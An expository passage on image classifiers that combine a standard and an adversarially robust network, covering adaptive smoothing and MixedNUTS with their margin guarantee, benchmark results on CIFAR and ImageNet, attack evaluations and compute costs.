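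Instead of choosing between two networks, a system can run both and mix their outputs. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, give class $i$ the score

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

where $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the probabilities from the standard and the robust network, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the robust one.

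Suppose that the robust network chooses class $y$ for every allowed version of a picture, with a probability at least $m$ higher than that of any other class. This $m$ is its margin. The attacker can do no worse to the standard network than make it completely certain of some wrong class $i$, so that $g_y - g_i = -1$. The lead of $y$ over $i$ in the mix is then

$$(1-\alpha)(g_y - g_i) + \alpha(h_y - h_i) \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha) + \alpha m$$

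This is positive whenever

$$m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0.75$, the margin must exceed one third. Suppose the robust network gives "dog" 0.60 and "cat" 0.20, and the attacker makes the standard network give "cat" 1.00. The mix then gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.40, so it predicts "dog". If the robust network instead gives "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.25, the margin is only 0.30, and the mix predicts "cat" by 0.44 to 0.41. At $\alpha = 0.5$ or below, no margin is large enough.

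The guarantee needs no assumption about the standard network, and it holds however much the attacker knows. It works only because the system mixes probabilities, which can't exceed 1. If it mixed raw output scores instead, an attacker could make the standard network's scores large enough to outweigh any margin. The guarantee's weakness is that the margin has to hold for every attack within the budget, and for most adversarially trained networks, researchers can only estimate the margin by running attacks.

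The same rule lets a confident standard network correct the robust one on clean pictures that the robust network gets wrong by a small margin. This requires the robust network to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. A robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had an average margin of 0.77 on attacked pictures it got right, but only 0.43 on clean pictures it got wrong. The standard network showed the opposite pattern, with a margin of 0.99 on the attacked pictures it got wrong.

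The system therefore has to recognise when the robust network is likely to be wrong, not whether an input has been attacked. The margin is a usable but imperfect sign of this. At $\alpha = 0.75$, more than half of the ResNet-18's mistakes on clean pictures have margins too large for the standard network to overrule, since the median margin of those mistakes is 0.378.

Even a constant $\alpha$ gives a good trade-off. Bai and colleagues mixed two WideResNet-34-10 networks, one trained normally and one trained with TRADES at $\beta = 6$. One mix reached 89.19% accuracy on clean images and 53.73% under 20-step PGD. Zhang and colleagues' TRADES network with $\beta = 1$, which is half the size of the mix, was about half a point less accurate on clean images and 4.6 points less robust.

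### Varying the mix with the input

In adaptive smoothing, a third network, the mixing network, computes $\alpha$ for each picture from internal activations of the two frozen networks. Bai and colleagues prove that some choice of $\alpha(x)$ makes the system correct whenever either network is, as long as differently labelled pictures are more than twice the budget apart. But their proof sets $\alpha$ to 0 exactly when the standard network's answer is correct, which requires knowing the right answer. The theorem doesn't establish how easily a network could learn such a rule.

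The mixing network gives the attacker a new target. It resembles an earlier detector of adversarial pictures, whose detection rate fell almost to zero when attackers targeted the detector and the classifier together. Bai and colleagues therefore trained it on increasingly strong attacks and tested each version on CIFAR-100. The robust network alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack:

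| Attack used to train the mixing network | Clean | PGD, mixing network hidden | PGD, full access | AutoAttack | AutoAttack aimed at $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, mixing network hidden | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| PGD, full access | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| Two of AutoAttack's four attacks | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

"Hidden" means that the attacker can't use the mixing network's gradient. The last column adds an attack designed to lower $\alpha$. In the first row, giving PGD access to the mixing network lowered accuracy by more than nine points. The mixing network is therefore a weakness, and training it against stronger attacks removes only part of that weakness.

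Bai and colleagues also limit the range of $\alpha$ in their best systems. One CIFAR-100 system keeps it between 0.84 and 0.99. With this limit, even an attacker who completely controls both the mixing network and the standard network can't overturn an answer whose margin is above 0.19 after the system rescales the networks' scores.

### Making better use of the robust network's confidence

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, keep $\alpha$ fixed and change the confidence of the two networks instead. The system treats the standard network as completely certain of whatever it predicts. This gives an attacker little extra, since the standard network is nearly certain of its mistakes under attack anyway. For the robust network, the system shifts and scales its scores $z$ to have mean zero and variance one, and then computes

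$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(z + c), \qquad z' = s\,|u|^p\,\mathrm{sgn}(u)$$

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that pushes negative values towards zero. The power $p$ shrinks small scores and enlarges big ones. On CIFAR-100, the chosen values are $c = -2.14$, $p = 3.57$, $s = 0.612$ and $\alpha = 0.986$, which makes the required margin 0.014. If the two highest scores are 6 and 3, the margin after the transformation is almost 1. If they are 3.0 and 2.8, the margin is about 0.001, which is below the required margin, so the standard network determines the prediction.

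The system needs no further training. It finds these values as follows:

1. Attack 1,000 pictures and record the robust network's scores at the smallest margin found on each picture it still gets right.
2. For each of 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, transform these scores and set $\alpha$ so that 98.5% of the margins meet the requirement.
3. Choose the combination that leaves the fewest of the robust network's clean mistakes above the required margin.

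On CIFAR-100, about half of the robust network's clean mistakes stayed above it, so the standard network couldn't correct them. On 1,000 test pictures, MixedNUTS still reached 82.8% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, compared with 77.6% and 39.9% for a mix without the transformation. Accuracy was about the same on the pictures used to choose the values as on the rest of the test set, so overfitting isn't a concern.

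The table compares both systems with the robust networks inside them, using the lowest robust accuracy on RobustBench (RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and RobustBench for CIFAR-100). On CIFAR-10 the two systems use different robust networks:

| System | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network in MixedNUTS | 93.27% / 71.07% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% / 69.71% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
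| Robust network in adaptive smoothing | 93.25% / 70.69% | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% / 68.06% | 85.21% / 38.72% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gained 7.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.9 points of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing gained 2.1 points more clean accuracy than MixedNUTS but lost 3.1 points more robust accuracy. Both methods did much less well on CIFAR-10, where MixedNUTS gained 1.9 points and lost 1.4, and adaptive smoothing lost more robust accuracy than it gained in clean accuracy. On ImageNet at 4/255, MixedNUTS raised a Swin-L's clean accuracy from 78.92% to 81.48% and lowered its robust accuracy from 59.56% to 58.50%.

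### Attacks on MixedNUTS and the cost of two networks

MixedNUTS could look robust only because its gradients are uninformative. The standard network's all-or-nothing output has no useful gradient, and GELU is nearly flat for low scores. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked a smooth substitute that uses the standard network's ordinary probabilities and mostly bypasses the transformation, then tested the resulting images on MixedNUTS itself.

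This gave the 41.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. When the attack didn't bypass the transformation, the figure was 42.97%, and the gradient-free Square Attack fooled the system on 12 images that the other attacks had missed. The choice of attack therefore changed the measured robustness by more than the 0.9 points that MixedNUTS seems to lose. The people who designed the defence also designed the attack, and an outsider might find a stronger one. In April 2026, RobustBench still listed their figure as the lowest known.

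Running two networks also requires more parameters and computation. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 499.5 million parameters, compared with 266.9 million for the robust network alone, and needs 39% more computation per image. Adaptive smoothing needs 51% more. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS doubles both the parameters and the computation.

### Recovered accuracy or borrowed accuracy

The robust network inside MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 75.22% on CIFAR-100 both with and without the transformation, so the whole gain comes from the standard network, a ResNet-152 with 91.38% clean accuracy. The ResNet-152 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of photographs. The mixed systems therefore have more parameters and more training data than the robust network alone, so their gains don't count as recovered accuracy.

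Bai and colleagues tried to rule out size as the explanation by training a TRADES network as large as a MixedNUTS system on CIFAR-10. The larger network did no better than the original TRADES network. But they kept the original training settings, which they say probably didn't suit the larger network, so this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

The mixes do show that many of the robust network's mistakes were unnecessary for its robustness. A picture that the network misclassifies even without an attack adds nothing to its robust accuracy, so classifying that picture correctly needn't make the network less robust. MixedNUTS corrected a net 8% of the CIFAR-100 test pictures and lost robustness on fewer than 1%.

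These mixed systems are also evidence against the idea that fixed weights are the obstacle, because two fixed networks with a fixed mixing rule form one larger fixed network. A single ordinary network can do about as well. On CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 came within 0.6 points of MixedNUTS's clean accuracy and was 2.3 points more robust, with fewer parameters. On CIFAR-10, it beat both mixed systems on both measures.
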